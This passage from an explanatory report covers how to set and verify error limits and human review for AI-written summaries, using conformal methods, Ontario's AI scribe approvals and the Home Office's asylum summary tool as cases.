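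For safety screening, the hospital should set a target for the share of defective summaries among those that skip review, as in the table above, rather than rely on a guarantee of agreement. A judge that passed every summary would meet a 90% agreement target here, because 94% of the summaries are sound.

There is also a limit to what any cut-off can achieve. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, shows that if a share μ of outputs is defective and the target is α, any method must withhold at least

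(μ − α) ÷ (1 − α)

of the outputs. To get from 6% to 2%, even a perfect check would have to withhold 4.1% of the summaries. The hospital's judge withholds 13.6%, and 2.1% of the rest are still defective. A team can do this calculation before it builds anything. If the minimum is already more than its reviewers can read, it needs a better summariser or a looser target.

### Conformal methods for summaries and extractions

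Conformal methods also choose a cut-off from labelled cases. They need no assumptions about how the model works, but the calibration cases and the new ones must be exchangeable, as when both are random draws from the same stream of documents. The general version, conformal risk control, starts with a loss between 0 and 1 for each document that can only fall as the system flags more. It picks the cut-off with the fewest flags for which

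(total loss on n calibration documents + 1) ÷ (n + 1) ≤ α.

Bedi and colleagues use this in CARE to flag unsupported sentences. A summary has a loss of 1 if it contains an unsupported sentence with no flag, and 0 otherwise. With 350 calibration documents and a target of 15%, at most 51 may have a loss of 1. On five collections of medical documents, CARE flagged 8% to 24% of summary sentences, and 5.7% to 12.8% of summaries still had an unsupported sentence with no flag. Withholding whole summaries to meet the same target would have rejected 28% to 84% of them, so flagging sentences preserves much more usable text. But a 15% target is loose, because it would allow 1,500 of the hospital's 10,000 summaries to contain an unsupported sentence with no flag.

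The guarantee also covers only the flagging of sentences, not their correction. In the trial of CARE, clinicians edited unsupported sentences at similar rates whether or not the sentences were flagged.

Conformal factuality deletes doubtful claims instead of flagging them. In *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, Mohri and Hashimoto (2024) split each answer into claims and score each claim. For every calibration answer, they find the lowest cut-off score above which all claims are correct. With 99 calibration answers and a 10% target error rate, they apply the 90th smallest cut-off to new answers, so that on average at least 90% of those answers contain no false claim. On biographies written by GPT-4, this raised the share of fully correct answers from about 30% to 80% and kept most of the claims.

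Stricter targets can remove most claims. On questions that require combining several documents, *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) reports that a 95% target kept only 4% to 31% of claims and left about half to nine tenths of answers empty. An empty answer counts as a success because it contains no false claim. In summaries, deleting a true claim that looks doubtful can also create an omission. A filter might remove the invented examination from summary C, but it can't restore the missing allergy, and it might delete the allergy from a summary that included it.

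*Document Summarization with Conformal Importance Guarantees* (Kuwahara, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that guarantees a limit on omissions. A model scores each source sentence for importance, and the method keeps every sentence above a cut-off calibrated on 100 documents. On transcripts of company earnings calls, the target was to keep at least 80% of the important sentences in at least 80% of documents. With the best scoring model, the method met this target but removed only 37% of the text, although experts had marked just 10% as important, so the result is closer to a trimmed transcript than a summary. A language model can rewrite the extract to make it shorter, but the guarantee then no longer applies. Even so, the rewritten extracts kept important content more often than summaries a model wrote directly from the transcript, which reached the required level in only 55%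 to 70% of documents.

*Conformal Alignment* (Gui, Jin and Ren, 2024) presents a method for deciding which whole machine-written radiology reports to release and which to send to experts. The method trains a small model to predict whether a report is good, then releases a new report only if it scores higher than nearly all the bad ones in the calibration set. On average, the share of bad reports among those released stays below the target. A report counts as "good" in this example if it is similar enough to an expert's report, so errors in the expert's report make the guarantee less reliable.

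### How the guarantees fail

**Overall accuracy can be high even when one category has many errors.** Shrestha and Kim (2026), in *Conformal Prediction for Risk-Controlled Medical Entity Extraction Across Clinical Domains*, had GPT-4.1 extract drugs, conditions and other details from 1,000 American drug labels. Another model judged 97.7% of the extractions correct, so a single cut-off with a 5% error target accepted everything. Only 74.3% were correct in the section on use in children, but that section supplied less than 2% of the extractions, so its errors barely affected the average. With a separate cut-off for each section, the method sent all of the paediatric extractions to human review, along with 60% of those about drug interactions and 41.5% of those about contraindications.

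**A method may not guarantee its error target.** In the same study, the team extracted findings from chest X-ray reports with a 10% error target. 59.3% of GPT-4.1's extractions and 19.6% of Llama 4 Maverick's went to review, yet 12.4% and 13.0% of the accepted extractions, respectively, were wrong. The team chose each cut-off from the observed error rate, with no upper bound to allow for chance. The same shortcut failed about half the time for Jung and colleagues. Conformal risk control also requires that more flagging never increases the loss. *Conformal Risk Control* (2022) proves that otherwise the error can exceed the target by almost any amount.

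**An average guarantee may fail for a particular team.** *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains that conformal risk control keeps the loss within the target on average over many possible calibration sets and many new cases. A hospital has only one calibration set, and if that set is unrepresentative by chance, the cut-off can be too low for months. Selective evaluation gives a stronger guarantee, because its target holds with a stated probability for the calibration set the team actually drew.

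**The documents may change.** Kotte applied cut-offs set on one dataset to another where the model's error rate was already above the target, and the accepted outputs missed the target in 14 of 16 cases. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) also found in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* that the guarantee failed when new data differed from the calibration data. Smaller changes may do less harm. Jung and colleagues' method still met its targets at least 90% of the time when they calibrated it on some chatbots and tested it on others.

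**The labels may be wrong in the same places as the judge.** Bedi and colleagues tested this by adding errors to their calibration labels. On one set of consultations, CARE still met its 15% target when the labels missed up to 20% of unsupported sentences at random. When the label errors matched the judge's own mistakes, the share of summaries with an unflagged unsupported sentence rose to 16% or 17% in two collections and 27% in a third. Teams that use one company's models for both labels and scores are particularly at risk. Labels from people are safer.

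### Objections to counting costs

An organisation can set the level of review without putting an exact price on a missed allergy or a lost appeal. In the hospital example, the passed summaries are worth reviewing if one missed defect is worse than the cost of 60 reviews. Managers and clinicians can often judge this without agreeing on a figure in pounds. Lonkar suggests using monetary losses only where there is evidence for them, and otherwise reporting the rate of errors in each grade of severity.

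A cost rule based on the overall defect rate can also neglect a group that suffers a disproportionate share of the harm. Suppose 500 of the 10,000 summaries are of consultations held through an interpreter, 100 of these are defective, and the judge catches only half of the defective ones. The judge passes 410 of the group's summaries, of which 50 (12.2%) are defective, compared with 1.6% of the other summaries it passes. At a loss of £200 per missed defect, the hospital-wide rate of 2.1% would lead the hospital to leave all the passed summaries unread. Applying the same rule to each group separately would send the 410 to reviewers, who would remove one defect for every ten summaries they read.

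Separate calculations work only for groups that the hospital has thought to examine and has enough labels for. For a small group, reviewing everything is safer until the hospital has enough labels. The hospital may also decide that no group should face a much higher risk than others, even where the calculations alone would not justify extra review.

The hardest objection to setting review by expected cost is that someone whose asylum claim or benefits appeal depends on a summary may have a right to have a person read the evidence. Savings on thousands of other cases don't compensate that person for a mistake in theirs, yet minimising expected cost allows small gains for many people to outweigh a serious loss for one. An organisation should first decide which cases require a full reading of the source, then apply the cost rule only to the rest.

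Hard limits on named severe errors partly answer all three objections. Lonkar shows why a good average can't replace them. A system that is perfect on nine equally weighted criteria but always gets allergies wrong averages 90%, which beats a system that scores 85% on all ten. Lonkar proposes requiring a system to reach a minimum overall score and to keep the upper confidence bound on each named error's rate below a fixed maximum. If no cut-off meets every limit within the available review time, the system can't be used without full review, and the team may not relax the limits after seeing the results.

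A limit on severe defects also changes which policy is cheapest. Suppose the hospital will accept at most 20 severe defects in 10,000 summaries. In the severity example, reviewing only the flagged summaries leaves about 41, which is over the limit. Adding the £1 check of allergies and medicines to the passed summaries leaves about 12 and brings the total cost to £14,080. Reading every summary at 80% detection leaves the same number but costs £40,000.

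Verifying these limits takes large samples. To verify a limit of one missing allergy in 1,000 records with 95% confidence, the hospital would need to check about 3,000 records and find no missing allergies. With five such limits, it would need 99% confidence in each to be 95% confident in all five, which takes about 4,600 records per limit. Sampling cannot verify a limit of zero.

### Levels of review

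The table below gives a suggested starting level of human review for each combination of evidence and severity. The columns show the severity of the worst error that could plausibly get through, since an average can hide that error. "Tested" means that the team has used its own documents to measure the defect rate and how well the automated check and its reviewers perform. A new model, type of document or group of people returns the system to the top row.

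| Evidence | Minor and easy to reverse | Could change a decision, but others would probably notice in time | Severe or irreversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not tested | Review everything during a trial | Review everything against the source during a trial, with planted errors | Do not use; test on past cases |
| Tested, and the defect rate among passed outputs is above the review threshold or uncertain | Review flagged outputs and a random sample of the rest | Review everything, with flagged outputs in a separate queue | Review everything and check named severe errors separately; do not use if any hard limit fails |
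| Tested, with the upper bound for passed outputs below the threshold and all hard limits met | Audit random samples; also review flagged outputs if they exceed the threshold | Review flagged outputs and a random sample of the rest | Review flagged outputs, check every output for named severe errors, and take a larger random sample |
| The person affected is entitled to a full human reading | Read the source in every case | Read the source in every case | Read the source in every case |

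## Approving a system and monitoring it in use

An organisation that sets its level of review from error rates has to measure those rates before it approves a system and keep measuring them afterwards. Two public bodies fell short of this. Ontario's purchasing agency approved 20 AI scribes after testing each on two consultations. The British Home Office ran a much larger trial of AI summaries of asylum interviews, in which specialists checked every summary, but it dropped that check when it put the tool into general use.

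### Ontario's approved scribes

To compile a list of approved AI scribes that health-care providers could buy, the purchasing agency Supply Ontario sent every bidder recordings of the same two simulated consultations. Medical professionals who marked the resulting notes found errors in those from all 20 vendors that the agency later approved, according to the Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026). Nine vendors' notes contained made-up information, such as blood tests that nobody had mentioned or the statement "no masses found". Twelve vendors' notes named a different drug from the one the doctor had prescribed. Seventeen vendors' notes left out key details of a patient's mental health problems in at least one consultation, and six of those did so in both.

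These errors had very little effect on the vendors' scores, because accuracy was worth only 20 of the 530 points, about 4%. A presence in Ontario was worth 159, or 30%. Vendors needed 371 points overall, with no minimum for accuracy. A vendor with zero for accuracy, system security and bias controls could still have scored 437. Supply Ontario rejected the Auditor General's advice to give such criteria more weight. It agreed to set minimum scores in future, which would help more, because under a weighted total a strong local presence can make up for wrong drug names. But its reply mentions minimums only as a way to emphasise security and privacy, so accuracy may still not get one.

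The audit's results may be out of date. Canadian Healthcare Technology (2026) reports that the tests took place before Ontario recommended the scribes to doctors in 2024. Today's versions may well be better, but if they have changed, the old tests can't justify approving them.

Another reply is that doctors have to review the notes anyway. The C.D. Howe Institute (2026), a Canadian think tank, considers the errors a manageable risk with disciplined purchasing and human review. Doctors had guidelines telling them to check the notes, but the Auditor General found that they did not have to confirm in the software that they had. Supply Ontario has agreed to look into whether future contracts can require this confirmation. A sign-off would record who accepted each note, but a doctor can click a button without reading carefully, and even careful readers miss many errors.

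### What two test cases can show

Two test cases can be enough to reject a product. If a scribe left out key mental health details in 5% of consultations, the chance of it doing so in both tests would be 0.05², or one in 400. The scribes from the six vendors that failed twice therefore almost certainly leave out such details in more than 5% of consultations like these.

Two notes without serious errors are almost no evidence that an AI scribe is safe. If a scribe makes a serious error in a share d of consultations, it passes two tests with probability (1 − d)². Setting this to 5% gives d = 1 − √0.05, or 78%, so a scribe that passes both could still make serious errors in three quarters of consultations. Two tests also can't rank vendors reliably, because a scribe that fails in 10% of consultations passes both 81% of the time, and one that fails in 40% still passes both 36% of the time.

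Testing many vendors does not make up for having only two recordings. One unclear drug name could account for all 12 wrong drugs. If vendors' errors on the same recording correlate at 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.3 = 6.7, and the 40 notes carry about as much information as six independent ones.

If a vendor's notes on 60 different consultations had contained no serious error, the upper bound on its rate of serious errors would have been near 5%. For 20 vendors that means 1,200 notes, or 200 hours of marking at ten minutes each, which seems reasonable for products that a province recommends to its doctors. The recordings should include accents, interpreters and poor sound. Supply Ontario asked vendors to describe how they controlled bias but did not ask for test results. The buyer should also run the products itself. In Ontario the vendors made the notes offline and signed a statement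 that they had not edited them, but a vendor could still have processed a recording several times and sent in the best note.

### The Home Office's summaries of asylum interviews

The British Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) describes trials of a tool that summarises asylum interview transcripts for the officials who decide the claims. The transcripts can run to 50 pages or more. Two decision-making units took part, chosen because they were available. In May and June 2024, 60 officials used the tool and 15 did not. In September and October, 45 used it and 15 did not. The officials logged 334 cases with the tool and 95 without it.

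Specialists read every summary before an official saw it and removed 9% as inaccurate or incomplete. Officials who had summaries spent 23 minutes (32%) less on each transcript, according to their own logs, which implies a fall from about 72 minutes to 49. In a sample of the decisions, quality was similar whether or not officials had summaries.

This was a far better test than Ontario's, with real cases and a comparison group. But the specialists had already removed the worst summaries, so the result on decision quality does not apply to unchecked ones, and the 23 minutes don't include the specialists' time. The trial was also too small to detect a moderate change in quality. Even if checkers had examined every logged case, and half the decisions were sound, the margin of error on the difference between the groups would have been

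1.96 × √(0.25 ÷ 334 + 0.25 ÷ 95) = 0.114,

or about 11 percentage points. They examined only a sample.

The quality scores, which came from the Home Office's casework assessment system, Calibre, are also in doubt. The Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration's *An inspection of asylum casework*, which covers June to December 2025, found that some units were not carrying out the second-level checks meant to keep these assessments reliable. Inspectors calculated from Calibre that 54% of decisions over a year were satisfactory, while the Home Office's analysis gave 62%, and nobody could reconcile the two figures.

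Critics also often cite the finding that 23% of users were not fully confident in the summaries. Only 26 officials answered that survey, so the 23% was probably six people.

The Home Office's AI tool for summarising asylum interviews went into general use on 27 April 2026. In *Asylum* (Norris, 2026), a written answer to Parliament, the minister then responsible said that the tool's arrangements for evaluation and feedback were still "being set out". Home Office specialists checked 203 summaries between then and July. *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (Illingworth, 2026) reports from official disclosures that 139 passed and 45 (22%) failed. Summaries that failed or raised a query were due for a second review, and 30 of the 56 that got one failed again.

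Open Rights Group, which obtained many of these figures, objects in *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions* that the Home Office checked only 0.3% of summaries. That percentage relies on a rough estimate of 70,000 cases, which Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools* also gives, and the true number of summaries could be much lower. The low percentage is also the weaker part of the group's case, because a random sample's precision hardly depends on its share of the total. If the 203 summaries checked were a random sample, the 95% interval for the failure rate is 17% to 28%. If only the 30 that failed twice are counted as failures, the rate is 15%, with an interval of 11% to 20%. The more serious problem is that checking a sample protects only the claimants whose summaries are in it.

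Both rates are higher than the trial's 9%, but the trial used a different review standard. Missing information was enough to remove a summary from the trial. In the later checks, a summary failed only if it was useless for getting to know the case or scored 2 or less for consistency. Illingworth points out that the marking form also has a score for whether the most important facts are missing, but a low score on that measure does not fail the summary. A clear and consistent summary that left out a period of detention could therefore pass. Under the trial's standard, the failure rate in general use might well have been higher than 22%.

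The Home Office says that officials must read all the evidence and that the tool does not decide claims. Alsherif and Deen (2026), in *AI in Asylum Decisions*, object that officials do not have to verify the summary against the transcript. Both statements can be true, since an official can read both documents without comparing them. Illingworth argues that the tool saves the 23 minutes only to the extent that officials read the summary instead of the transcript. This is slightly overstated, because a reader who already knows the outline of a case can read the transcript faster, and some officials described the summary as a refresher. But the trial did not record how much of each transcript officials read, so its results can't show how much of the saving came from reading less. The trial summaries also had no references to the transcript, which made errors harder to trace.

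Claimants are the people most likely to notice a missing fact, but the Home Office does not tell them it has used AI or show them the summary. In October 2026, the Home Office said it had committed to publishing updated evaluations, according to Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026). The Chief Inspector had asked Open Rights Group for more information while choosing topics for next year's inspections.

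### Comparing the system with what it replaces

Whether to use a system depends on how well people do the same work, as well as on the system's failure rate. Palm and colleagues (2025) report that reviewers flagged 31% of AI-written clinical notes and 20% of notes by physicians. The difference was 11 percentage points, so a buyer who saw only the 31% would have overestimated the harm of switching.

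Physicians are supposed to correct AI notes before signing them. To bring the AI notes level with their own, they would have to correct 35% of the flagged AI notes ((31 − 20) ÷ 31). That is slightly more than the quarter to a third of planted errors that physicians caught in AI-drafted patient messages. The tasks differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the quality of the signed notes depends as much on the physicians' review as on the AI scribe.

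For a fair comparison, people and the system should work from the same source, and reviewers should apply the same standard to both without knowing who wrote what. The markers in Ontario assessed only the vendors' notes, so their results don't show how many doctors would have missed the same mental health details.

Without an AI summary, an official would still read the transcript of an asylum interview. A trial should therefore compare the quality of decisions made with and without summaries, which would take many more cases than the Home Office's trial had. The inspectors found only 54% of decisions satisfactory, but that figure can't be compared with the 22% of summaries that failed, because the two measure different documents. The finding is still a reason not to rely on officials to catch the summaries' mistakes. The inspectors found that relevant facts were poorly recorded and assessed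 in the case files, and people who overlook facts in a transcript are unlikely to notice that a summary lacks them.

### What the rules require

Official rules mostly require human oversight without setting a standard for how many errors it must catch. The EU AI Act's oversight provision covers systems that the Act classes as high-risk, so an organisation must first establish whether its summariser is one. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, detect malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. Providers must also supply the system in a way that helps overseers stay aware of automation bias, particularly if it provides information for human decisions, as a summariser does.

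Awareness of automation bias may not be enough to prevent it, and Article 14 doesn't require anyone to measure how many errors reviewers catch. It requires two people to verify a result separately only for certain systems that identify people biometrically. A provider could therefore give reviewers every control Article 14 lists, and they could still miss most omissions. Testing how many seeded errors reviewers catch would give much better evidence that they can oversee a system effectively.

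These requirements were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation that year postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI covered by the EU product laws in Annex I. A system already on the market by the date that applies to it can generally stay on it under the old rules until its design changes significantly. An organisation buying a summariser now should therefore write what it needs into the contract, including links to the source and notice of any change of model.

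NHS England issued guidance on AI scribes in April 2025. According to the Auditor General of Ontario, NHS England told NHS organisations to use only products registered with the medicines regulator as Class I medical devices, the lowest-risk class, and required vendors to meet clinical requirements on accuracy. This conflicts with Fox and colleagues' account of the regulator's position, which is that such tools are not medical devices if a clinician reviews the output. A British hospital should check which position applies to its product. Registration would not show the product's error rate on the hospital's own consultations.

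Government departments may also fail to follow official guidance. The Home Office confirmed to Parliament that it had not followed the UK government's AI Playbook for its asylum tools, according to Alsherif and Deen. A legal opinion commissioned by Open Rights Group concluded that the tools were probably unlawful.

### Monitoring after approval

A system that passed its tests can get worse when its developer changes the model, when new kinds of document arrive or when reviewers become less careful. Suppose the hospital from the earlier examples approved its summariser when 6% of its summaries were defective before review, and its reviewers catch 80% of the defects in the summaries they read.

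Each month, auditors compare 200 randomly chosen summaries with the records. The sample includes summaries that the LLM judge passed, and auditors see each one as the model wrote it, without the judge's verdict. The hospital fixes the number in advance so nobody can shrink the audit in a busy month. It also keeps the review standard it used for approval so the monthly rates stay comparable.

After any change to a model or prompt, the hospital retests the judge. If only the judge has changed, the team can run the new version on summaries that people have already labelled, provided the team did not use them to write the new prompt. If the summariser has changed, people have to label some of its new summaries. Between audits, the share of summaries that the judge flags can give early warning of a problem without extra work. However, a steady share is weak evidence that nothing is wrong, because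 judges miss so many omissions that a summariser could start leaving out allergies without changing the share much.

Every three months, the hospital repeats the test of its reviewers with 40 seeded errors, because the log of their corrections can be misleading. If reviewers read only flagged summaries, the summaries they read contain 420 of the 600 defects in every 10,000. Reviewers who catch 80% of those 420 defects correct 336. If they become less careful and catch 60%, they correct 252. The log then shows a quarter fewer corrections, which looks like an improvement in the system.

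Voluntary reports are even less complete. Home Office officials can send faulty summaries to an inbox, which received seven reports in four months, according to Illingworth. At the failure rates in the specialists' sample, officials would have come across seven faulty summaries in roughly the first 30 to 50 they read. Logs and inboxes still help identify the kinds of error that occur, especially if reviewers mark factual corrections separately from changes of style.

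Small groups need separate audits. If 5% of consultations take place through an interpreter, a monthly audit of 200 will include only about ten of them. The hospital therefore checks an extra 50 from that group every three months and leaves these out of the overall rate. The Home Office's trial also had too few cases to test whether outcomes differed for all the groups it needed to consider.

The hospital should decide before launch which results it will act on. The table gives a possible set of rules, with the chance that each will trigger when nothing is wrong and when something is wrong.

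| Result | Chance if all is well | Chance if there is a problem | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 or more of the month's 200 summaries are defective | 2% (defect rate still 6%) | 84% (rate has risen to 12%) | Review every summary |
| 50 or more of the last three months' 600 are defective | 1% (rate still 6%) | 74% (rate has risen to 9%) | Review every summary |
| 8 or more of the 50 from one group are defective | 1% (group's rate is 6%) | 81% (group's rate is 20%) | Review every summary for that group |
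| Reviewers catch 26 or fewer of 40 seeded errors | 2% (they still catch 80%) | 79% (they now catch 60%) | Give reviewers fewer summaries and more time, then test again |
| 2 or more of the month's 200 omit an allergy | 2% (1 in 1,000 omit one) | 60% (1 in 100 omit one) | Stop using the system |

The three-month rule is meant to catch slow decline. If the defect rate rose gradually to 9%, a single month's audit would find 20 or more defects only about a third of the time. The allergy rule is the weakest, because in any one month it has a 40% chance of missing even a tenfold increase. For errors that serious, the hospital should also compare the allergies in every summary with the record, as in the £1 check described earlier, and apply the same limit to what that check finds.

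Some alarms will be false. Even if nothing had changed, the first rule alone would have a 2% chance of being triggered each month, so it would be triggered in about one year in five. The hospital would then do some unnecessary reviews, which is acceptable because it would also notice most real deteriorations within a month or two. After a real deterioration, it should return to the lower level of review only when it has found the cause and a fresh random sample has met the original approval limits. The manager who can order the stop should not have targets that depend on the time the system saves.
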